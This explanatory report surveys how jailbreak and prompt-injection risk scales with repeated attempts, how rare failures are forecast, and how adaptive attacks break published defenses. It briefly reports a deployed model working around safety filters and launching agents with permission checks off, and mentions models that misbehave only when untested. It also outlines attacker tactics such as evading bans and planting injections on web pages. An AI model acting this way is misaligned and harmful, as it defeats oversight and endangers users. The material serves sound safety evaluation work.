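Suppose 100 attempts per request succeed on 70% of requests and α is 0.4. Then 1,000 attempts per request should fail on only 0.30 × 10^(−0.4), or 12%, of requests, for an ASR of 88%. By the same formula, reaching an ASR of 95% would take about 8,800 attempts per request.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. When SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, it was wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, was wrong by 12.04 points. It assumes that an attack that fails 100 times on a request will never succeed, but many such attacks do succeed within 1,000 attempts. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler method predicted 77% and SABER 89%, while the actual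 figure was 93%. SABER's average error is low partly because, in a few combinations, the attack had already succeeded on almost every request after 100 attempts, which makes prediction easy. The error also rose from 1.7 points to 2.9 when SABER was fitted on only 40 of the requests.

Which attack is more successful can change as the number of attempts increases. With one attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that uses a trained model to write additions to the request did better than random text changes. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 attempts they succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attack. The trained attack probably works well on some requests and hardly at all on others, while random changes have a small chance of working on nearly all of them. A ranking of attacks or defenses by ASR@1 may therefore be reversed for an attacker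 who can retry even a modest number of times.

SABER's forecasts cover additional attempts on the same kinds of requests, with the same attack, model and judge, but not the failures that may appear across millions of different user queries.

### Does the exponent stay fixed?

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation. In Biroli's model, borrowed from the physics of glass, a harmful answer has to cross a barrier. Each request has a baseline barrier A, and each rewording of it adds a random barrier H. The probability of a harmful answer at temperature T is

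p = e^(−A − H/T)

with an upper limit of 1. Averaged over rewordings, a request's success rate is e^(−E), where E is its effective barrier. E follows roughly a normal distribution across requests, so the success rate follows a log-normal one. Under a Beta distribution, requests ten times harder are rarer by a constant factor, however far into the tail one looks. Under a log-normal distribution, the factor itself keeps growing, so very hard requests are scarcer and the surviving share falls faster and faster. The exponent rises roughly with the logarithm of N instead of staying fixed.

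In Biroli's measurements on Qwen2.5-3B, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. A fixed exponent fitted to a small test would then underestimate an attacker who makes many attempts. This agrees with the low forecasts that Hughes and colleagues got for the most vulnerable models.

Biroli fitted the barrier model to 100 rewordings per request and predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 attempts on two Qwen models. The predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for SABER's Beta distribution. On the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate until fewer than one request in 1,000 survived, which is less than half a request in Biroli's list of 400. The fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 rewordings, or 30,000 answers per request. That is more than the 10,000 attempts it predicted, so the result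 supports the theory but doesn't yet offer a test that needs fewer answers. Most of the experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing its text, although Biroli reports that the barrier model's structure also held for random changes to letters.

The barrier model treats the number of rewordings and the number of answers drawn from each one separately, while other work combines them. Answers to the same rewording share its barrier H, so if H is high they will probably all fail. Biroli calculates that extra answers help the attacker about as much as new rewordings, up to a limit near e^A. With the average baseline barrier, this limit is about 8 answers per rewording for Qwen2.5-7B, 15 for Gemma-2-9B and fewer than 2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Past it, an attacker gains more from a new rewording. A test that draws many answers from a few rewordings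 will therefore understate what an attacker could do with the same number of attempts spread over more rewordings.

A third account predicts an even faster rise in attack success. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, consider the safest requests on a list. If some have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, the average follows a power law. If a strong attack gives every request at least some minimum success rate, the surviving share after k attempts becomes

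1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

where C and ν are constants and e^(−μ) is the highest chance that any request has of surviving one attempt. Once k is well above 1/μ, the exponential factor dominates. With a minimum success rate of 1%, for example, fewer than one request in 20,000 would survive 1,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues saw this faster fall when they attacked Llama-3.2-3B with optimized prompts, while a stronger GPT model under attack stayed close to the power law.

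Biroli replies that the surviving share for any finite list eventually falls exponentially. In a list of 400 requests, after enough attempts, only the hardest request contributes much to the surviving share, which then falls exponentially, as it would for any single request. In random subsets of the data, the exponential fall began later when the subset contained more requests.

A judge's false positives can produce the same pattern, because they keep the recorded success rate above zero even for a request on which attacks never succeed. For Qwen2.5-3B, Biroli estimates that the hardest request begins to dominate after about 100 attempts under a lenient judge and after more than 10,000 under a stricter one. People who checked a sample agreed with 14% of the lenient judge's flags and 79% of the stricter judge's.

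Each account makes a different prediction about what happens as testers add attempts and requests:

| Assumption about success rates | Surviving share as attempts increase | Effect of adding more requests |
|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution | Falls with a fixed exponent | The power law continues to larger N |
| Log-normal distribution | Falls with a steadily rising exponent | The change to an exponential fall comes later |
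| Every request has a minimum success rate | Changes to an exponential fall | The change stays at about the same N |
| Some requests are immune | Levels off | The level stays about the same |

Telling the first two rows apart takes thousands of requests, because their predictions may differ only when very few requests are left unbroken. It also takes a judge with almost no false positives, or people who review every apparent success on the hard requests. Checking for a plateau is much easier. The Opus 4.5 figures would fit a plateau at 63%, but a power law fitted to the results for 10 and 100 attempts would reach 79% at 1,000. A tester with 100 such scenarios could make 900 more attempts on each of the 37 or so in which the first 100 failed. The attack should succeed in none of them if there is a plateau, and in about 16 if the power law holds.

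Neither smooth distribution describes the Opus 4.5 figures well. Fitted to the results for one and ten attempts, a Beta distribution predicts 85% at 100 attempts and a log-normal about 90%, far above the measured 63%. Three numbers from one test can't show how well these distributions forecast in general, but they are a reason to check a forecast against at least one long run before relying on it.

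### Better prompts or more samples?

So far, the attacker has drawn attempts at random, but an attacker can also use computing power to improve a prompt before using it. Beyer and colleagues calculated that, for five attacks that improve prompts step by step, one step took as much computing power as drawing between 35 and 392 answers, depending on the attack.

Consider an attack in which one step of improving the prompt takes as much compute as generating 92 answers. If the current prompt succeeds 1% of the time, 92 more answers give a 60% chance of at least one success, and a single improvement step would rarely help as much. If the prompt succeeds only once in 100,000 tries, 92 answers give a chance of less than 0.1%, and improving the prompt is a better use of the compute. Attackers should therefore improve a prompt until it has a usable chance of success and then sample many answers to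 it.

Beyer and colleagues found that drawing 100 to 200 answers was the most efficient way to match the harm that the original attacks achieved with one. This cut the computing needed by up to a factor of 100. For higher levels of harm, the best number of answers was near 500, the most they tried. Drawing the answers at the end worked about as well as spreading them over the improvement steps. Only one attack consistently produced better prompts as it went on, though a second did so to a lesser extent. Much of the others' apparent success may have come from the extra tries, so a fair test should compare such an attack with plain resampling that uses the same amount of computing.

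Sampling many answers without optimizing the prompt also has limits. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 1,000 answers to each unmodified request succeeded for 65% of requests, while sampling 50 answers to each optimized prompt succeeded for 84%. The number of samples also changed which model looked more robust. Against one attack, Gemma 3 1B looked more robust than Llama 3.1 8B with a single answer per prompt, but less robust with 50. The judge's false positives may explain some of this reversal.

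### Bans, rate limits and new accounts

These calculations assume that nobody stops the attacker. A provider that detects attacks can close the account, which changes the result a great deal. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails, escapes the ban and is back at the start. The chance of eventual success, s, therefore satisfies

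s = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × s, so s = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 1% and d = 20%, s is about 5%. Without bans, the attacker would be certain to succeed eventually. When p is much smaller than d, s is close to p/d, so a 20% chance of a ban has about the same effect as a limit of five attempts. If the simple split that fits the Opus 4.5 figures were correct, the same bans would lower the success rate of an attacker with unlimited attempts from 63% to 18%.

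A rate limit delays a successful attack but doesn't prevent it. At 100 attempts a day, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt succeeds after ten days on average. The delay helps only if the provider uses it to notice the attack or fix the weakness.

Providers cannot raise d as far as they like, because filters also flag harmless requests. If one harmless request in 10,000 led to a ban, a customer who made 5,000 requests a year would have a 39% chance of losing the account within the year.

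Attackers can get around a ban, most obviously by opening a new account. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per account has about a 50% chance with 14 accounts and a 95% chance with 61. A ban adds the price of accounts to the cost of the attack, so it works best where accounts are expensive or tied to a verified identity. Attackers can also word their attempts to look like ordinary requests, which lowers d.

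The attacker can also practice on a privately run model, where nobody can impose a ban, and use only the best prompts on the real target. Gray Swan's collection of attacks that worked on several models shows that some prompts carry over. If each failure carried a 20% chance of a ban and practice raised p from 1% to 30%, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned would rise from 5% to 68%.

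An attacker who uses prompt injection may not need an account with the provider. They can put the instructions on a public web page, and each AI agent that reads the page gives them another attempt. If 10,000 agents read the page and the injection works on one in 1,000, about ten will follow the instructions. The accounts involved belong to the victims, so banning them would not stop the attacker. The provider has to find and block the malicious text instead.

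## Can failures too rare to appear in a test be forecast?

Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models receive billions a day. If 1,000 random queries produce no harmful answer, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which still allows three million failures in a billion queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with one harmful prompt in every 100 million prompts it receives. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in real use would contain about 100.

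### A probability for every query

A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, instead uses each query's elicitation probability, its term for a prompt's true success probability, p. A query with a p of one in 1,000 and one with a p of one in a trillion will both almost always get a harmless answer, but the model is much more likely to fail on the first. If a few test queries have a much higher p than the rest, a larger set probably contains some with an even higher p.

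Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for n future queries:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest p among them;
- the behavior frequency, which is the share of queries with p above some threshold, such as 50%;
- the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Measuring p by sampling takes a lot of compute, so most of their experiments used proxies. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, they had a model write 100,000 queries and chose one sentence that contained a key fact. They then computed the probability that the model under test would answer with exactly that sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. Another proxy was the probability of the sentence's most informative word, given the words before it. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole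 answers and counted those that contained that word anywhere.

These proxies all differ from harm itself. The fixed sentence leaves out every other way of giving the same information. The keyword probability assumes that the attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer. A count of answers that contain the keyword could include refusals that mention it.

### Extending a line beyond the test

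The forecasting procedure, which Jones and colleagues call the Gumbel-tail method, has five steps:

1. Estimate p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Rank the scores. About i/m of all queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest, and this share is called the survival.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the survival for the ten highest scores.
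5. Extend the line to a survival of 1/n, read off the score there and convert it back to a probability.

The score is −2.63 for a p of one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for one half. The score has no upper limit, so a rising line never predicts a probability above 1.

Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. The highest p is one in 10,000, the tenth-highest is one in a million, and the ten scores lie on a line. A tester who draws one answer to each query has at least a 99.8% chance of seeing nothing harmful. Yet between the level that one query in 100 reaches and the level that one in 1,000 reaches, the score rises by 0.41, which means that −log p shrinks by a third. If the line continues, −log p shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries:

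| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the worst query | Worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (the test) | 4.0 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 6.5% |

The aggregate risk grows faster because many queries contribute to it. If a model answers each of 100,000 queries once, the same line implies about a 10% chance of at least one harmful answer, although no single query has a risk above 1.7%.

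Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Just as the average of many independent values tends toward a bell curve under broad conditions, the largest tends toward one of three standard shapes. With one of these, the Gumbel distribution, each equal step up in score cuts the share of queries above it by the same factor, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

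The theorem does not show that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type, or that 1,000 queries are enough for the line to appear. Jones and colleagues support the choice by analogy with training, where a model's average −log p on the correct text falls roughly as a power of the computing used. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of search, so −log p for the worst query might fall the same way. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but only experiments can show whether it works.

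### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel-tail method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50. A log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

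The Gumbel-tail forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer who makes one forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to, and the method provides no error bars. With larger tests, the average error of the Gumbel-tail forecasts fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude at 100 test queries to 1.3 at 1,000, while the log-normal method barely improved.

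The advantage was larger for the behavior frequency, where the average errors were 0.8 and 3.7 orders of magnitude, than for the aggregate risk, where they were 1.3 and 2.5.

The experiment with sampled answers was closer to real use. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest p in the test would stay the highest. When the highest p rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. But Jones and colleagues usually drew 100 answers per query, so the smallest nonzero p they could record was 1%, which leaves only two orders of magnitude in which a forecast can be wrong.

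They also wrote about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. The worst-query forecasts were off by 0.06 orders of magnitude, half the error of the log-normal method. When they combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

Checking a forecast requires running the larger set of queries, so the largest sets in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Forecasting for a billion queries from a test of 1,000 extends the line twice as far on the logarithmic scale, and nobody has checked such a forecast.

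### Making harmful answers common

A forecast needs an accurate p for each test query, and plain sampling is a slow way to get it. Importance sampling draws answers from a different model that misbehaves often, then corrects for the difference. If P(y | x) is the probability that the model under test gives answer y to query x, and Q(y | x) is the probability that the unsafe model gives it, then

p = the average of h(y) × P(y | x) / Q(y | x), over answers y drawn from Q

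where h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose p is one in 10,000 and the unsafe model gives harmful answers half the time, each about 5,000 times as likely as under the model being tested. Of 500 answers, about 250 will be harmful, and each will count as 1/5,000. Their sum is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones at all.

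Angell and colleagues build the unsafe model by shifting the original model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, away from refusal. A larger shift produces more harmful answers, but the original model may almost never give those answers. A few answers with large weights can then dominate the estimate. To limit this, they blend the two models' token probabilities or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from 10,000 plain samples.

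This check covers only fairly common failures. Angell and colleagues left out queries for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it does not confirm their smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion for the small model Phi-4. If the unsafe model misses a type of harmful answer that the original model sometimes gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

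They then used extreme value theory to forecast the risk on other queries, using their estimates of p instead of the fixed-sentence proxy. Estimates for 30% of their paraphrased requests predicted well how high the risk would go in the other 70%. But a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both parts, so the result supports forecasts for new wordings more than for new kinds of request.

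### Searching for rare inputs

The randomness can also come from the input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token at temperature 0. They used three tiny models with one to four layers, and tokens whose true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

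The importance sampling methods use gradients, which show how changing an input token would affect the output, to pick inputs more likely to produce the target token. If they find no input that produces the target, their estimate is zero. Activation extrapolation can give a nonzero estimate without finding one. Its best version records the model's final activations on n inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target. With 65,000 inputs, this gives over four billion combinations with little extra computation. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, in which case some combinations could never occur in the real model.

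Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's comparison, and both did better than plain sampling. However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not know. They did this partly because their error measure could not handle estimates of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the methods on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for those tokens.

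Parulekar and Liu's own method uses multilevel splitting, which *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) had earlier applied to networks such as image classifiers. Splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. It needs a score for how close each input comes to causing a failure. The tester might draw 1,000 random inputs, keep the 100 with the highest scores, and copy them until there are 1,000 again. The tester then makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes an input's score below the lowest score among the 100 kept. The tester repeats these steps until the surviving inputs cause failures. If this takes six rounds and a tenth of the inputs survive each one, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

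If no input can cause a failure, the rounds would continue forever, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen limit and report zero. This estimate doesn't prove that failures are impossible. For example, small changes to the inputs might never lead to an isolated group of failing ones.

Text is harder to change gradually than an image, because replacing one word can alter the score abruptly. Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by changing the activations instead. Their estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation but varied more from token to token. Which method did better depended on the penalty for underestimates, and a heavy penalty favored activation extrapolation because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and some of its estimates were far too low where that distribution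 did not match the real one.

Two other methods are further from being usable safety tests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples whole answers with a random walk through possible texts, but Angell and colleagues note that its experiments measure readability in a model trained on children's stories. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates probabilities for simple networks whose weights are still random, without running any inputs through them.

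The methods also require different access to the model:

| Method | What it estimates | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | p for one query | Many answers to the query |
| Gumbel-tail forecast | The highest p among n new queries | A random sample of queries, and p for each |
| Importance sampling of answers | p for one query | The model's weights, to build an unsafe version |
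| Importance sampling of inputs | The share of inputs that cause a failure | The probability of each input, and gradients |
| Activation extrapolation | The share of inputs that cause a failure | Sample inputs and internal activations |
| Multilevel splitting | The share of inputs that cause a failure | A source of random inputs, a gradual score and many model runs |

A tester who can only query a commercial model is mostly limited to plain sampling and forecasts based on those samples. To save money, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the ten highest.

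### When the test lacks the most dangerous queries

Extending the line works only if the same kinds of query produce the highest scores in the test and in use. Suppose one query in 10,000 comes from an unusual group that the model handles badly. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a million queries in use will contain about 100. If the test misses the unusual group, its ten highest scores may still fit a line perfectly, but that line describes only the ordinary queries.

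Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

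Jones and colleagues trace forecast errors to three causes. Chance variation in the top ten scores usually makes the forecast too high. A tail that curves can make it too high or too low. A kind of query missing from the test makes it too low. They generated the queries for each topic by giving one model the same instruction repeatedly, so the queries were probably more alike than those of real users. This may be why their forecasts were more often too high than too low.

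A better formula can't recover information that the test lacks, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model. They fine-tuned it so that a line through the highest scores in a small set would predict the highest scores in a larger one. In a game where small models had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. A gentler version cut the error on the WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. Such training needs large sets of scored queries of the relevant kinds. It may also teach the model to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked thousands of longer answers for such leaks and found none.

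Queries in deployment may also come from a different distribution than those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that even if two distributions are almost identical by common measures, their highest scores can be arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. Wu and Hilton describe a harder case, in which a model checks for signs that it is being tested and misbehaves only when it finds none, so its scores in an ordinary test might give no warning. They suggest estimating the probability of failure over a distribution broad enough to include, however rarely, any input the model might receive in deployment, but no current method can do this for a large model.

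Some failures are discovered only in use. Anthropic reports that, while monitoring its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks and, very rarely, starting other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Even at 0.01%, collecting ten examples would take about 100,000 outputs, and collecting ten of a behavior 1,000 times rarer would take about 100 million. At some point, a behavior becomes too rare for any practical number of test runs to reveal what triggers it or how serious it gets.

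Monitoring draws on many real queries, but it catches a failure only after it has happened. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during use and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This could warn a developer before the first failure if the risk rises gradually.

All these forecasts treat queries as random draws, but an attacker may search for the worst one. In the invented example, the line implies that only about one query in 100 trillion has an elicitation probability of 90%. Ordinary users would probably never send such a query, but an attacker who improves a query step by step might find one after far fewer attempts.

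## What does a test show about an attacker who adapts?

Suppose a flaw in training makes a chatbot comply with any harmful request that contains one particular six-digit code. A tester who adds random codes to harmful requests has a one-in-a-million chance of success on each attempt. After 10,000 failures, the tester can correctly report a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on that chance. But anyone who knows the code succeeds every time. An attacker who guesses codes at random, without repeats, needs about 500,000 attempts on average to find it. If the refusals become slightly less firm with each correct digit, the attacker can work out the code one digit at a time, in at most 60 attempts.

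Let p(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds, and D(a) the probability that the test draws attack a. The test estimates the average of p(a), weighted by D(a). An attacker who can choose wants the maximum of p(a), which is 1 in this example although the average is one in a million. Only a weak link connects the two:

p(a) ≤ average success rate / D(a)

Suppose an attack always works, but the test has only a one-in-a-million chance of drawing it on each attempt. To rule it out, a tester must show that the average success rate is below one in a million, which takes about three million failed attempts. If the test would never draw the attack, D(a) is zero and no number of failed attempts can rule it out.

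An adaptive attacker studies the defense and changes the attack in response. Many published tests instead use a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks collected before the defense existed or without regard to it.

### Earlier failures with image classifiers

Researchers first met this problem in programs that label images. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people barely notice, yet the program mislabels it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting such images and broke all of them. For each method they chose a new loss function, the score an attack program uses to measure its progress.

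Developers responded by testing their defenses against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 defenses they selected from leading conferences. Most of these defenses gave no more protection than an ordinary model.

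The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. Some had chosen a loss function that an attack could fully optimize without succeeding. One defense made the network's internal activity jump after tiny changes to the image, which left gradient-based attacks with no direction to follow. Misleading images still existed, but those attacks could not find them. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and no single strategy worked on all 13 defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, so the label "adaptive" is weak evidence of how hard the testers tried.

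### Twelve defenses for language models

Many developers of defenses for language models went back to testing against static attack sets, or ran a standard attack without adjusting it to the defense. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published new tests of 12 such defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Three of the defenses add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate filter, and two run a hidden check that relies on the attacker not knowing its details.

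The attacks came from four families: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human testers. In all four, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the results and uses the most promising inputs to propose the next ones. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues picked the family they thought most likely to work.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two of the prompt-based defenses were Spotlighting, which marks off trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of workplace and travel tasks for AI agents, succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success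 rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, rose from 2% to 96%. The other two training-based defenses, one of them Circuit Breakers, failed in every case tested.

The results also depend on the model behind the defense. The table gives the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which a static attack template succeeded and the share in which the search found a working injection within 800 queries.

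| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

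GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack without any defense, so the static test could not have shown whether a defense helped it. The search shows that some defenses did help, at least a little. PIGuard gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the most protection, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Search attacks succeed more often than static ones partly because they can retry. The search could use up to 800 queries, while the static attacks used one fixed template. But retrying is unlikely to explain most of the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because half of the successful searches against that model when defended by Spotlighting took 14 queries or fewer.

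Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the study's scenarios, an injection cannot change such a plan, so the attack would fail by design. These defenses suit only some tasks, but the poor results for the 12 defenses the study tested do not apply to them.

### Five hundred people and one search program

For the human tests, Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. They did not know which defense, if any, was in place.

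The contest and the search program had 29 scenarios in common. In each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the participants, because many of them tried each scenario independently and the program had only one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

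The contest also shows that the average success rate of attacks can be far below the maximum. On one Prompt Sandwiching task, only 0.2% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini at medium reasoning effort succeeded, yet together the participants defeated every challenge. The average doesn't rank defenses reliably either. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. PromptGuard is a filter and can only block attacks, so it would have lowered the rate for any fixed set of submissions. The rate rose because people sent different submissions to the two versions.

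### Campaigns that succeed late

A short adaptive test can also mislead. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in the standing instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. An attacking program, posing as an ordinary user, sent ten messages per round and based many of the next ten on those that had come closest to extracting the secrets. The researchers counted a defense as broken when the leak score reached 0.9 out of 1, which would happen if one answer revealed all three secrets.

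After 25 rounds, no defense had broken. In longer campaigns, input screening broke at round 39, extra security rules broke at round 49, and markers around the user's text broke at round 84. Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's lasted until round 247, and stating the rules at both the start and the end lasted until round 277. Scores stayed near zero for most of each campaign and then jumped in a single round.

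A tester who stopped the last campaign after round 276 would have seen 2,760 attempts without a break, which gives an upper bound of 0.11% on the success rate per attempt. One break in 2,770 attempts is consistent with that bound. But the attacker then has a prompt that worked, and how often it works again matters more than the average success rate over the attempts that led to it.

The order in which the defenses broke is weak evidence of their strength, because each defense faced only one campaign. If two defenses had the same constant chance of breaking in each round, one would still last at least seven times as long as the other in about a quarter of such comparisons.

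One defense held, an output filter made of ordinary code that blocks any answer containing text from the standing instructions. It leaked nothing in what Deep and colleagues count as 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds would be 0.02%. (They describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000 attacks and a bound of 0.01%.) But messages within a campaign build on one another, so a claim about new campaigns should count the runs, each of which is one campaign. Three of the six runs used the filter alone, and the bound on the chance that another 500-round campaign would break it is 63%. The other three combined the filter with further defenses, and pooling all six lowers the bound to 39%.

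These bounds apply only to this attacker and to leaks that the scoring program could detect. The scorer and the filter both looked for exact matches with the secret text, so an answer that got past the filter would almost always score zero. As Deep and colleagues acknowledge, both would miss a secret that the model encoded or reworded. The attacking program learned from the same scores, so it was not rewarded for finding such leaks. The zero is good evidence that the filter blocks verbatim copying, which is what its code does, but almost no evidence about other leaks.

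### Stronger attackers in 2026

By late 2026, attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public injection contest succeeded against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked whether this low rate meant the models were safe. They had 16 agents work together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 queries in total. They switched off Gemini's external defenses to test the model itself.

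Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. The attacking agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When they ran on any of three weaker Gemini Flash models, they broke none of the 100 scenarios in 150 queries. Each of those results gives an upper bound of 3.0% on the share of similar scenarios that the same attacker would break. The stronger attacker broke 13% in 150 queries. Both figures are correct because they describe different attackers.

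The scenarios may make the model look weaker than it would be against a real criminal. The attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a health reading, and a model that carries out such an action might still refuse to send out passwords. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals deliberately, to test whether the model follows the right person's instructions rather than whether it recognizes danger. They also point out that an attacker could chain harmless-looking steps into a harmful one.

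An attacker who learns can change how risk grows with the number of attempts. With random retries, the pace of new successes slows as the easy scenarios drop out. In this test, the first 150 queries broke 13 scenarios, and the next 170 broke 21 of the remaining 87. At a constant pace, 74 scenarios would have survived the full budget instead of 66. The counts are small, so chance could explain the difference, and the search by Nasr and colleagues usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries. Still, a risk forecast that assumes random retries could be too low for an attacker who learns.

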